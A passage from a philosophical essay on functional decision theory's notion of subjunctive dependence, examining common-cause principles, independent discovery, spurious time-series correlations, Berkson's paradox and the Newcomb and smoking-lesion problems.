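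The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Reichenbach's principle for objective probabilities, so that version doesn't apply to her table. Yudkowsky applies a principle of the same form to degrees of belief. I think that step is defensible, but it needs a separate argument.

One defence uses a different example of ignorance, in which someone has forgotten how strong gravity is and two people are about to drop stones from the same height in Paris and Tokyo. Her estimates of the two falling times rise and fall together. Learning more about the stones doesn't remove this correlation, but learning the strength of gravity does. There is no correlation across actual drops here either, because stones dropped from that height always take about the same time. Yet the falling times clearly depend on gravity, so a node can stand for something real even if the correlation exists only in one person's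 beliefs and vanishes once she learns the node's value.

The objector can still point to one difference, which is that gravity could have been stronger, whereas 678 × 987 could not have been 669168. If she rests her objection on that difference, it changes from an objection about ignorance into the earlier objection to counterpossibles, which the two-by-two table does not answer.

### When a node fits and nothing depends on it

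The argument also has a weakness in the other direction, because a belief can require an extra node when there is no dependence. Suppose the inspector remembers that the two calculators' cases are the same colour but forgets whether they are pink or green. Her table for the colours looks just like her table for the displays. A node for "the colour they share" would screen off one case's colour from the other's and let her avoid the same bad bets. But the colours match by coincidence, and repainting one case would not change the other.

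A defender of the logical node can trace the error to the inspector's memory. She remembers that the colours match because somebody looked at both cases, so her memory is an effect of both colours. Knowing about a common effect makes independent causes correlate, as knowing that the grass was wet did for the rain and the sprinkler. A graph that includes her memory therefore needs no further node. This explanation doesn't apply to the displays, because she can fill in their table before anyone has switched on either calculator, when neither display has had any effects she could know about.

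The fact that a node fits a correlation is also weak evidence that it is the common cause, because any correlation in classical probability theory can have a "hidden" common cause. We can always enlarge the set of events to include one that meets Reichenbach's four conditions. *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* points out that these conditions also don't distinguish a common cause from a direct causal link. If A causes B, then A itself can serve as C. The conditions even allow a common cause that logically implies both effects, as "the product is 669186 and both calculators display it" would. *Distinguishing Causality Principles* (2012) attributes these weaknesses to the definition, which contains only probabilities and doesn't require that C be able to affect A and B. It calls this the deepest problem with the principle.

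We can find the product's value independently, which is one advantage it has over a hidden event constructed to fit the displays. A person with a pencil can work out 678 × 987 without looking at either calculator, then predict the displays of both, and of a third.

Yudkowsky attributes "causelike behavior" to his node, meaning that it plays the part of a cause in the graph. He disclaims any Platonic picture in which the product exists somewhere and acts on the machines. The table and the bets support this modest claim. It is also compatible with Reichenbach's principle, at least as Hofer-Szabó words it in *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*. His version requires a common cause only where we can exclude a direct "causal (or logical)" connection. Full descriptions of two working calculators, together with the laws of physics, imply that both will show the same number, although neither display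 alone implies the other, because someone could smash one of the calculators.

### From a node to a dependence

Subjunctive dependence is a stronger claim than causelike behaviour, because it is about what would have been different. It also has a direction, which screening off cannot supply, because the middle link of a chain screens off just as a common cause does. Three graphs therefore fit the inspector's table equally well:

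X → O → Y

X ← O ← Y

X ← O → Y

Feasible interventions rule out the first two, because tampering with either display doesn't change the product. Any arrows between the product and the displays must therefore start at the product.

Testing those arrows directly would require changing the product, which again means supposing something impossible. The correlation in the inspector's beliefs suggests where to draw the arrows, but it cannot replace that supposition.

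*Operationalizing FDT*, a post about making functional decision theory precise, proposes defining logical causality by conditional independence alone. An agent draws a graph of the relevant logical facts by intuition, checks whether its own probabilities have the independences that the graph requires, and revises the graph until they do. An agent that already knows the facts has no correlations to check, so it must first "forget" the facts, for example by returning to an earlier stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. The inspector would have to forget the product while remembering that both displays depend on it, and the post does not propose a specific way to do that.

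The post also concedes that conditional independences don't always single out one graph, but expresses the hope that realistic graphs contain enough variables for a wrong arrow to conflict with some independence. It holds that such independences are the only part of causality that matters here. On this view, the objection about ignorance is much weaker, because the graph is only meant to describe a state of belief. But the view won't satisfy anyone who wanted a fact about the calculators, because "If the product had been different, both displays would have been different" then means little more than that the inspector's estimates change together.

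The same post offers another proposal, which does not require forgetting. It counts two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure. In symbols, with L for the length of the shortest proof, X and Y are dependent if

L(X and Y) < L(X) + L(Y)

A proof that the first calculator will show 669186 has to establish that 678 × 987 = 669186. A proof about the second calculator can reuse that step, so proving both facts together is shorter than proving them separately. This is true even for someone who knows all of arithmetic, so it is the most direct reply to the objection about ignorance.

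As it stands, however, the measure is symmetrical, so it gives the arrows no direction. It also counts too much as dependence. If the two calculators have the same design, both proofs will contain the same long argument that circuits of this design multiply correctly, so the calculators would count as dependent even while working on different products. Proofs about calculators of unrelated design would not share that argument, but they would still share the laws of electronics.

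## Independent discovery of the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two working calculators doing the same sum on different sides of the universe, so that a shared past can't explain why they agree. They write that anyone who found the calculators might suspect that humans and aliens had each discovered the axioms of arithmetic. Two species might likewise arrive separately at the same theory of rational choice. We might then speak of universals, laws of nature or mathematical structures that "underlie or explain the convergence", but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the relationship is "not necessarily 'causal'".

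Even if no event in a shared past explains why the alien calculator also shows 7336, a function that both calculators compute can explain the agreement.

We and the aliens presumably share a past in the early universe, but that is too little to explain the match. A different early universe might have left no stars, aliens or calculators, but it is hard to see how it could have led both species to build working adders that show 7337.

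Shared physical laws are a better objection. On both planets, three stones and four stones make a pile of seven, because stones don't merge or vanish when someone pushes them together. A species that lived among droplets, which do merge, might never have developed addition. The laws may therefore explain why both species found addition useful, even though they are not a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, because they are not an earlier event. Both species probably also had similar problems, such as dividing food and counting days.

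### Three explanations of one answer

The match has three possible explanations. The species might share background causes, such as a message or a visitor who left a textbook. They might have faced the same task and discarded every machine that failed at it. Or the mathematics might explain the match, since anything that adds 6288 and 1048 correctly gets 7336. To tell these apart, we can ask what would happen to the match if one species' history or task were different.

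| Explanation | Change one species' history, keep its task | Change one species' task, keep its history |
|---|---|---|
| Shared background causes | The match disappears, and so do shared quirks such as counting in tens | The match may survive, because people go on using what they copied |
| The same task | The match survives | The match disappears: a species that only adds hours on a 12-hour clock builds a machine that shows 4 |
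| The mathematics itself | Any two machines that add still agree | Any two machines that add still agree, though there may no longer be two |

The mathematical explanation is compatible with the other two, which are needed only to explain why both machines add. Perhaps neither species had ever checked this particular sum. Traders who discarded every machine that got small totals wrong could still have kept one with a fault at 6288 + 1048, and then the displays would differ.

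The two species share only a type of task, which is not a common cause of their discoveries, though a critic could call it one. For example, one famine may have taught people on Earth to count grain, and another may have taught the aliens, but neither famine affected both planets.

The example of rational choice is weaker because philosophers have not converged on a theory of it, even though they live on the same planet and have access to the same books. Errors in addition are easier to catch, since a trader soon notices when a machine adds badly.

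### Counting multiple discoveries

Nobody has met the aliens, so the nearest evidence comes from people who made the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such cases, which the sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, puts at some 150. Merton had by then collected 264 himself. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found 1,434, which took him a decade, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

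Many readers of these lists concluded that discoveries are inevitable. Kelly (2010) reasons that if inventions do converge, replaying history would produce the same ones in much the same order. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

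Simonton's statistics suggest something different. In 1978 he argued that the number of people who make each discovery fits a Poisson distribution, which is what we would expect if many people try independently and each has a small chance of success. If m is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the proportion with exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Merton's 264 cases include 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. In a Poisson distribution with mean m, the ratio of pairs to triples is 3/m, so m would be about 0.85. The share of possible discoveries that nobody ever makes, P(0), would then be about 43%. For that share to be 1%, m would have to be about 4.6, and discoveries with four discoverers would then be more common than discoveries with two.

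This is an extrapolation, since no list can include the discoveries that nobody made. The Poisson model also fits badly for discoveries made by many people. With m at 0.85, we would expect at most one of the 264 cases to have six or more discoverers, but 11 do. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's, and in two modern databases, and they reject the model. They still agree with Merton that discoveries are inevitable, because they think discoveries arise from their historical context and not from isolated genius. But the long tail may only mean that some discoveries are much easier than others, and we can't use it to count the ones that everybody missed. Simonton later treated chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times helping or constraining it.

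The lists also consist of famous cases. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews estimates for ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten is about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where almost everyone submits finished protein models to one database, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. For US patents, the figure is about 0.02%.

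In Clancy's example, someone drops an idea, and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% or 3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then between 54% and 67%. Clancy thinks a second discoverer is more likely if people can see that the idea will be important. Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. We seldom know how many other people worked on the same problem as a successful discoverer and failed.

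### Were the discoverers independent?

For the alien example, whether people make the same discovery independently matters more than how often they do. Li and colleagues' method can't establish independence for modern papers. It counts papers as making the same discovery if later researchers cite each of them in place of the same earlier paper. The papers in each group therefore have a common ancestor by construction. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper. Merton made a similar point about science in general, writing that even researchers who are far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces".

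War comes closer to changing one side's history. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians spent decades developing different fields. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

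So a shared background strongly affects which questions people ask, but these cases give no reason to think it affects the answers to mathematical questions. Diaconis could use the Soviet results because they were just as correct in America.

People studying different subjects have also arrived at the same mathematics. A branching process is a model of a population in which each member leaves a random number of offspring. *Re-inventing Willis* lists six rediscoveries of it after its first appearance in the 1840s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson were studying the extinction of surnames, Ronald Fisher genes, and Paul Flory polymers. In each subject, one thing gives rise to several more of the same kind, so "the same task" only has to mean a task with the same structure.

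In one experiment, researchers gave students the data that led Johannes Kepler to his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. The data had no labels, so the students did not know it described planets. A third of them rediscovered the law, according to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*. This supports the explanation that people find the same function because they share a task, although most of the students did not find the law and all of them had learned algebra from other people.

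### The calculus and the Bernoulli numbers

The calculus is the best-known case of multiple discovery. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s but did not publish it. Gottfried Leibniz worked out his in 1675 and published first, in 1684. In 1676 Newton sent Leibniz two letters through the secretary of the Royal Society, and in the second he hid his central idea in an anagram. That October Leibniz visited London and read one of Newton's unpublished manuscripts. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society, whose president was Newton, sided with Newton in their dispute over priority. Historians now generally think Leibniz made the discovery independently, because his papers contained the calculus before the 1676 visit and his notes on Newton's manuscript are about infinite series.

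Even if historians are right that Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, both had read Descartes's geometry and wanted to find tangents to curves and the areas under them. This shared background helps explain why two people in one generation invented a calculus, but not why both methods give 1/3 for the area under y = x² between 0 and 1.

Newton thought in terms of quantities that change over time and Leibniz in terms of infinitely small differences, and their notations differed. If one had simply copied the other, we might expect the notations to match. But the two methods would agree on 1/3 whether or not Leibniz learned anything from the letters. The calculus is therefore weak evidence that people can make a discovery without a shared past, but it shows that the past and the mathematics explain different parts of the agreement.

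*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) describes a case with less contact between the discoverers. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers, such as 1² + 2² + … + n². They became explicit in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki, published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli, published in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty cites two scholars who examined possible links between these mathematical cultures and judged the discoveries independent. They also thought the numbers too specific to be an inevitable product of some general trend in science. But the numbers were already implicit in a formula of 1631, which Whitty says has a long prehistory in Greece, India and the Muslim world, so Seki and Bernoulli may have shared some distant sources.

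### Random digits and the digits of pi

Historians can look for letters and visits, but nobody could search the whole past of two species. We can instead ask whether the matching objects are too alike to have separate origins. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) propose a measure for this in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(s), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string s. This is the smallest size to which we can compress s without losing anything. A million zeros compress to almost nothing, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't compress at all, because no description of them is shorter than the full list.

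If K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y, then the information that the two strings share is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This is the number of bits we save by describing the strings together instead of separately. The formula holds only up to a constant, which depends on the programming language.

With this measure, Janzing and Schölkopf restate the causal Markov condition for single objects. Once we have the shortest description of an object's direct causes, its non-effects should not help us compress it any further. So if I(x:y) is well above zero, one object influenced the other or something influenced both. Detecting a correlation usually takes many observations, but this method works for a single pair of objects and, as *Entanglement, Complexity, and Causal Asymmetry in Quantum Theories* (2022) points out, doesn't need a joint probability distribution.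 That would be useful with the aliens, since we would have only one pair of species to compare.

Suppose two people each give us a list of a million decimal digits, and the lists are identical. A random decimal digit takes about 3.32 bits to specify, but a program of about 200 characters (roughly 2,000 bits at most) can print as many digits of pi as we like.

| The two identical lists contain | K of one list | K of both together | Shared information I |
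|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | About 3,320,000 bits | About 3,320,000 bits | About 3,320,000 bits |
| The first million digits of pi | At most about 2,000 bits | At most about 2,000 bits | At most about 2,000 bits |

A causal link is needed to explain why the random lists match. Perhaps one person copied the other, or both used the same book of random numbers. With pi there are at most about 2,000 bits to explain, and that number stays nearly the same if we compare a billion digits instead of a million.

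Janzing and Schölkopf use a smaller version of this example. Two people are asked for a string of 1,000 binary digits, and both write 1100100100001111110 and so on, which is pi in binary. If we don't recognize pi, it seems obvious that the two people agreed on the string beforehand, but once we do, Janzing and Schölkopf write, we can easily imagine that the match "was just a coincidence". Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that the length of a shared pattern is a poor guide to whether it needs a causal explanation.

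Both people may have chosen pi by coincidence, or their choices may have a common cause, since most people hear about pi at school. The match between their 600th digits is not a coincidence, because once both have chosen pi and calculated correctly, those digits have to match. Of the 2,000 bits, only the choice of pi is left open to a causal explanation, and the shared function explains the rest.

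Janzing and Schölkopf's method can make this separation because it measures shared information relative to what we already know. For example, the genomes of two unrelated people have a lot in common, but much less once we know that both people are human. Similarly, once we know that both lists are the digits of pi, they share almost no further information.

The same goes for the calculators. Given that someone entered 6288 + 1048 into each, a short program can work out both displays, so there is almost nothing left for a common cause to explain. If we and the aliens had each printed a table of the sums of all 100 million pairs of numbers of up to four digits, and every entry matched, we would still have no reason to suspect contact. But if both tables had the same ten misprints, scattered at random, we should suspect copying. For each misprint, it takes about 27 bits to specify which entry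 is wrong and about 5 more to specify the wrong answer, so the ten would add roughly 300 bits of shared information.

This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the alien calculators can agree without a common cause that explains the agreement, but it does not establish that their displays depend on the sum. Two pink cases also share only a few bits, so this measure alone would not distinguish a shared function from a coincidence. The earlier proposal to compare proof lengths uses a formula of the same form, but it treats a saving as a sign of logical dependence, while Janzing and Schölkopf treat one as a sign of a causal link.

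The measure also has two practical problems. No program can calculate K for every string. We can show that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but in general we can't prove that no short program exists. Someone who saw two identical lists of the digits of pi, starting at the billionth, might well take them for random digits and wrongly infer that one person had copied the other. K also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. If two people announced the same number and it took a century to calculate, we would suspect copying even if the program were short. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss replacing K with measures that we can calculate, including ones that limit a program's resources.

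### Numbers and cicadas

If no common cause explains why the calculators agree, arithmetic may seem to. Philosophers disagree about whether mathematics can explain physical facts, and they often debate the case of cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. In 2005 Alan Baker argued that biologists need a theorem about prime numbers to explain these cycles. A predator with a four-year cycle could meet 12-year cicadas every time the cicadas emerged, but 13-year cicadas only once in 52 years. Baker concluded that the explanation is partly mathematical, which he took as a reason to believe that numbers exist.

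The main reply is that the lengths of time provide the explanation, and the numbers only label them. Chris Daly and Simon Langford defended a view of this kind in 2009. If we lay 13 rods in a row, one for each year, we cannot divide them into smaller equal groups of two or more. We can state this fact about rods without mentioning prime numbers. Baker's defenders can answer that we would have to start again with 17 rods for the other cicadas, whereas the theorem covers every prime cycle.

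The reply also applies to the calculators. On any planet, 6288 stones and 1048 stones make 7336 stones, and we could say that both machines track this fact. But the fact is not an event in both species' past, so it is not a common cause either. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept the reply and keep their example, because they take no position on whether functions exist.

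## Coincidence, trends and selection: correlation without dependence

Two calculators can also match by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had chosen a green one for Paris, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. They conclude that neither colour subjunctively depends on the other, and that statistical correlation alone is therefore not enough for subjunctive dependence.

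A correlation is a relation between probabilities, so a single pair of pink calculators is not a correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with British fish and chips and Japanese tempura. Both seem to descend from a Moorish dish, which Sephardic Jews took to Britain and Portuguese traders took to Japan. That dish may be their common cause, but there is no clear sense in which the two cuisines correlate. To find a correlation between the calculators' colours, we would need many pairs, with one calculator from each city. We could then check whether both are pink more often than we would expect from the frequency of pink in each city.

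The green calculator test also can't show whether both colours depend on some third thing. Suppose one factory painted both cases from the same tin of pink paint. If the scribe had bought a green calculator from a different firm, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Swapping the Paris calculator therefore tells us only that nothing in Tokyo depends on it, just as tampering with the Paris display did. To find out whether both colours depend on a third thing, we have to change that thing. If the tin had held green paint, both cases would be green. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, "by coincidence" has to mean that no third thing determines both colours.

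### Matches among many pairs

A coincidence is less surprising once we count the chances it had to happen. Suppose 46 shops around the world each record whether the first calculator they sell each day is pink or green, and they do this for ten days. Both colours are equally likely every time. The probability that two particular shops agree on all ten days is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But 46 shops form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, so we expect about one pair to agree on all ten days. The probability that at least one pair does is about 0.64.

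If the matching shops are in Paris and Tokyo, someone who hears only about those two will think they must be linked. She can check by watching them for another ten days. If the shops are unconnected, they should match on about five days.

Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, recommends different names for two things called correlation. The empirical correlation is calculated from a sample, while the population correlation is a property of the probability distribution that produced the sample. For the two shops, the empirical correlation is 1 and the population correlation is 0.

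### Berkson's paradox

More data would show that the correlation between the two shops is misleading, but it doesn't help when the way we collect the data creates the correlation. Suppose a collector inspects 400 calculators. Half are pink and half are grey, and half of each colour are accurate. She keeps every calculator that is pink or accurate.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | 100, all kept | 100, all kept |
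| Grey | 100, all kept | 100, all thrown away |

Among the original 400, colour and accuracy are independent. Among the 300 she keeps, half of the pink calculators and all of the grey ones are accurate. Learning that a calculator in her collection is pink therefore lowers the probability that it is accurate from 2/3 to 1/2. But if she painted a grey one pink, it would still add correctly.

This is Berkson's paradox, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who explained in 1946 that two illnesses unrelated in the general population can correlate among hospital patients, because either illness can bring a person to hospital. The rain and the sprinkler became correlated for the same reason once we knew that the ground was wet. A place in the collection is a common effect of colour and accuracy, and everyone who studies only the collection is taking that effect as given. The correlation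 would be just as strong if she had kept 300 million calculators. It is also useful, so a visitor who wants to borrow an accurate calculator should ask for a grey one.

Selection can also produce correlation. If a museum accepts only pairs of calculators that match in colour, the colours within its pairs will correlate perfectly, even if the makers chose every colour by tossing a coin. Lists of multiple discoveries have a similar weakness, because they include only discoveries that at least two people made.

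### Trends

Two quantities that both change steadily over time will correlate even if nobody has searched for a match or selected the data. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gives an example from official statistics. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate and the Church of England's share of all marriages both fell, and the correlation between them was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting such a figure by chance were many millions to one.

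Yule thought the correlation was nonsense, though he imagined an enthusiast explaining both declines by the progress of science. He was also dissatisfied with the common reply that both quantities depend on time, writing, "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor". He blamed the usual test, which assumes that one year's figure doesn't help predict the next year's, whereas the share of church marriages fell without a break for years at a time.

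He illustrated the problem with two waves of the same length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle their correlation is zero. But over a short stretch both waves are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on whether the lines slope the same way.

Yule then generated unrelated series of numbers and calculated 600 correlations for each kind of series, using ten numbers from each series at a time. When the numbers were independent random draws, only 4 of the 600 correlations were above 0.8 or below −0.8. When they were running totals of random draws, 71 correlations were that strong. In the smoothest series, where rises tended to follow rises and falls tended to follow falls, 349 correlations (58%) were that strong.

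Johansen explains that the empirical correlation between two independent random walks, which are running totals of random steps, doesn't settle on a single value however long they go on. It can be anything between −1 and +1. Yule expected nonsense correlations to disappear if we could watch for long enough, which is true of his waves but not of random walks. If both random walks also have a steady trend, their correlation gets closer and closer to +1 or −1.

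Nearly fifty years after Yule's paper, economists were still publishing results with this fault. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and applied the standard test for a relationship. The test should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gave one in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they tried to explain one random walk by five unrelated ones, the rate rose to 96%.

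When Granger and Newbold compared the changes from one step to the next instead of the levels, the rate of false alarms fell to between 2% and 10%. They cite a study that tried to explain British consumption between 1947 and 1962 by the money supply and one type of spending. Its equation seemed to account for 99% of the variation in levels but accounted for none of the variation in yearly changes. They recommend looking at changes as well as levels, though they warn that this does not solve the problem in every case.

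### Sea levels and bread prices

Philosophers mostly discuss this problem through an example by Elliott Sober. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising, each for its own reasons. Sober illustrates this with invented figures for eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
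| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices*, argues that any two causally independent quantities will correlate if both keep rising. In his example, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain are each above average in half of the years. If they were statistically independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half of them. Such a correlation would refute Reichenbach's principle, which requires correlated events to be cause and effect or to have a common cause.

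Kevin Hoover and Daniel Steel both replied in 2003, and *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (San Pedro 2010) compares their answers. Hoover denies that the example contains a correlation. He argues that Sober found an association in a sample, which reveals a correlation only if a suitable probability model lies behind it. Johansen agrees, and calls the case a clear example of nonsense correlation. Granger and Newbold's advice to look at changes gives this view some support. In Sober's figures, the correlation between the levels is 0.99, but the correlation between the yearly changes is only 0.47, which is not unusual for seven pairs of unrelated numbers.

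Steel concedes much more. He accepts that the correlation is genuine and a counterexample to the principle as stated, but he holds that the principle cannot be applied to data with a trend. He relies on the fact that two groups can each lack a correlation but show one when combined. In the first four years, neither the sea level nor the price of bread is ever above average, and in the last four years both always are, so the two events are independent within each period. The correlation appears only when we combine all eight years.

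San Pedro agrees with Steel that the correlation is genuine, but doubts that it needs a cause. Reichenbach was trying to explain improbable coincidences, and it is not improbable that two steadily rising quantities have their high values in the same years. Hofer-Szabó shows that the correlation also depends on how we describe the events. "The sea rose this year" and "bread became more expensive this year" are both true every year, so each has probability 1. The probability of both together is also 1, which equals 1 × 1, so these events are not correlated.

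One could also look for something that screens off the sea level from the bread price. Knowing that a year is in the second half of the period tells us that both are above average, and learning about one then tells us nothing more about the other. But San Pedro, like Yule, finds it hard to see how a date could be a cause. Frank Arntzenius suggests that the sea level and the bread price at one time may together screen off their later values from each other, though he adds that we would not intuitively call this pair a common cause.

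The date raises a problem for putting a logical node in a graph, because it does much the same job as the node for the sum. Someone who doesn't know the year is unsure about both the sea level and the bread price, and learning the year removes both uncertainties. So if the displays depend on the sum, the sea level and the bread price would seem to depend on the date. I think they don't, because supposing an earlier date only takes us to a different column of the table and changes nothing in the column we started from. When we suppose that the sum is different, we are still asking about the same two calculators on the same day.

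Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain the example away and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. He proposes a version of the principle that is explicitly a fallible guide to inference. Whether or not the principle holds, the example counts against inferring dependence from correlation, because neither side thinks that cheaper bread would lower the sea in Venice or that a flood barrier there would affect British bakers. If Hoover is right, the example shows only an association, not a correlation, but anyone with eight years of figures would have only the association to go on.

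### Dependence without correlation

The opposite also happens. Suppose we enter 6288 + 1048 into two perfect calculators a thousand times. Both show 7336 every time. The correlation coefficient is

r = Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X × σ_Y)

where Cov(X, Y) is the covariance, which measures how far X and Y vary together, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far each varies by itself. Neither display varies, so the formula gives 0/0 and the coefficient is undefined. The displays are also independent in the sense of the product rule, for the same reason as the yearly rises in Venice and Britain, because 1 = 1 × 1.

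If each calculator makes occasional random errors, the displays vary and the correlation coefficient is defined. But the errors are independent, so the population correlation is zero. Yet the displays depend on the sum, with or without errors. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a functional reasoner does not imagine that 6288 + 1048 could have one answer this week and another the next. Running the calculators for longer will therefore never make the correct answer vary.

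Two players who cooperate every time they play also show no correlation in their record, even though their moves depend on the same decision function. Physical causes can lack a correlation with their effects too. A house fire depends on oxygen, but a survey of houses would find no correlation between fires and oxygen, because every house contains it. We could pump the oxygen out of a house, though, whereas we can't change the sum.

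Correlation can also be missing when everything varies, because two influences cancel. Suppose that each one-degree drop in the temperature outside cools a room by half a degree through its walls, and that a thermostat makes the heating put half a degree back. Over the winter, the room's temperature will not correlate with the weather. If we hold the heating fixed, however, the room gets colder when the weather does. The graph therefore contains an arrow from the weather to the room, even though the room would have been just as warm on a colder day with the thermostat working. We can call this dependence if we mean the single arrow, but not if we mean the overall effect. The same distinction applied to the auditor's verdict on the Paris display.

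A medical example avoids that choice of words. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Without a certain drug, the severely ill recover with probability 0.3 and the mildly ill with probability 0.6. The drug raises these figures to 0.6 and 0.9. Doctors give it to every severely ill patient and to nobody else. Then

P(recovery | drug) = 0.6 and P(recovery | no drug) = 0.6

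P(recovery | do(drug)) = 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.75

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.45

In the hospital's records, recovery doesn't correlate with taking the drug, although the drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 0.3. The patients who take it are sicker to begin with, which exactly offsets its benefit. Such an exact balance would be rare in practice, but in a small hospital a near balance would be hard to tell from an exact one.

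### What a match is evidence for

Correlation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for dependence. A correlation that persists in new data is still good evidence for predictions about the same population. Correlation can also be evidence of some connection, and Sober thinks this is the truth in Reichenbach's principle. He relies on the Likelihood Principle, according to which an observation favours the hypothesis that made it more probable.

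Suppose one calculator in ten is pink. The probability that two calculators are both pink is 1/100 if their colours were chosen separately and 1/10 if both were painted from one tin. Two pink calculators therefore favour the tin by ten to one, though someone with good reason to think they come from unconnected firms may still attribute the match to chance. Similarly, if two displays each show four random digits, the probability that both show 7336 is 1/10,000 if the digits have a common source and 1/100,000,000 if they don't, so the match favours a common source by 10,000 to one. But the match is equally probable whether a wire copies one display to the other or both calculators compute the same function, so it gives no reason to prefer the shared function to the wire.

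## A predictor and a lesion: the same statistics, different dependence

The pink calculator example shows that two things can match without either depending on the other, but it involves no decision. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss two older problems in which they think an agent should give up a sure $1,000 in one and take it in the other, even though the probabilities and payoffs are the same.

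The first is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice. He put the million in box B if he predicted that she would take only box B, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

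In the smoking lesion, a thought experiment Brian Skyrms described in 1980, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tells the same story with a gene in place of the lesion, and recalls that tobacco companies used to say the link between smoking and cancer might be only a correlation.

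### One table for two problems

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that renaming the variables turns Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion problem. Taking both boxes becomes smoking, and an empty box becomes cancer. Suppose that half of all agents choose each act and that, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's simplest model, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

| Probability | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Payoff |
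|---|---|---|---|
| 0.495 | Takes one box, which is full | Refrains, no cancer | $1,000,000 |
| 0.005 | Takes one box, which is empty | Refrains, cancer | $0 |
| 0.005 | Takes both boxes, and B is full | Smokes, no cancer | $1,001,000 |
| 0.495 | Takes both boxes, and B is empty | Smokes, cancer | $1,000 |

Someone who saw only the first and last columns could not tell which problem they came from, even with more data of the same kind. The causal graphs also have the same shape. An earlier disposition influences both the act and the prediction, just as the lesion influences both smoking and cancer.

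The graphs differ only when we add the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the function has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the function would output. In the lesion problem, it has an arrow to her act but none to the cancer, because a tumour's growth doesn't involve working out what she will decide.

A causal theorist may not accept a graph with logical arrows, but Yudkowsky distinguished the two problems without one. Suppose that before the predictor makes his forecast, someone offers the agent a contract that binds her to take only box B. Even a causal reasoner would sign, because signing makes the million more likely. She would not sign a contract never to smoke, because it wouldn't change whether she has the lesion. An experiment that bound people at random could therefore distinguish the two problems, although the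 table can't. But this only shows that the prediction depends on what happens before it, while the dispute is about an agent who chooses afterwards.

### What the three theories recommend

An evidentialist conditions on each act, treating it as news:

E(V | one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

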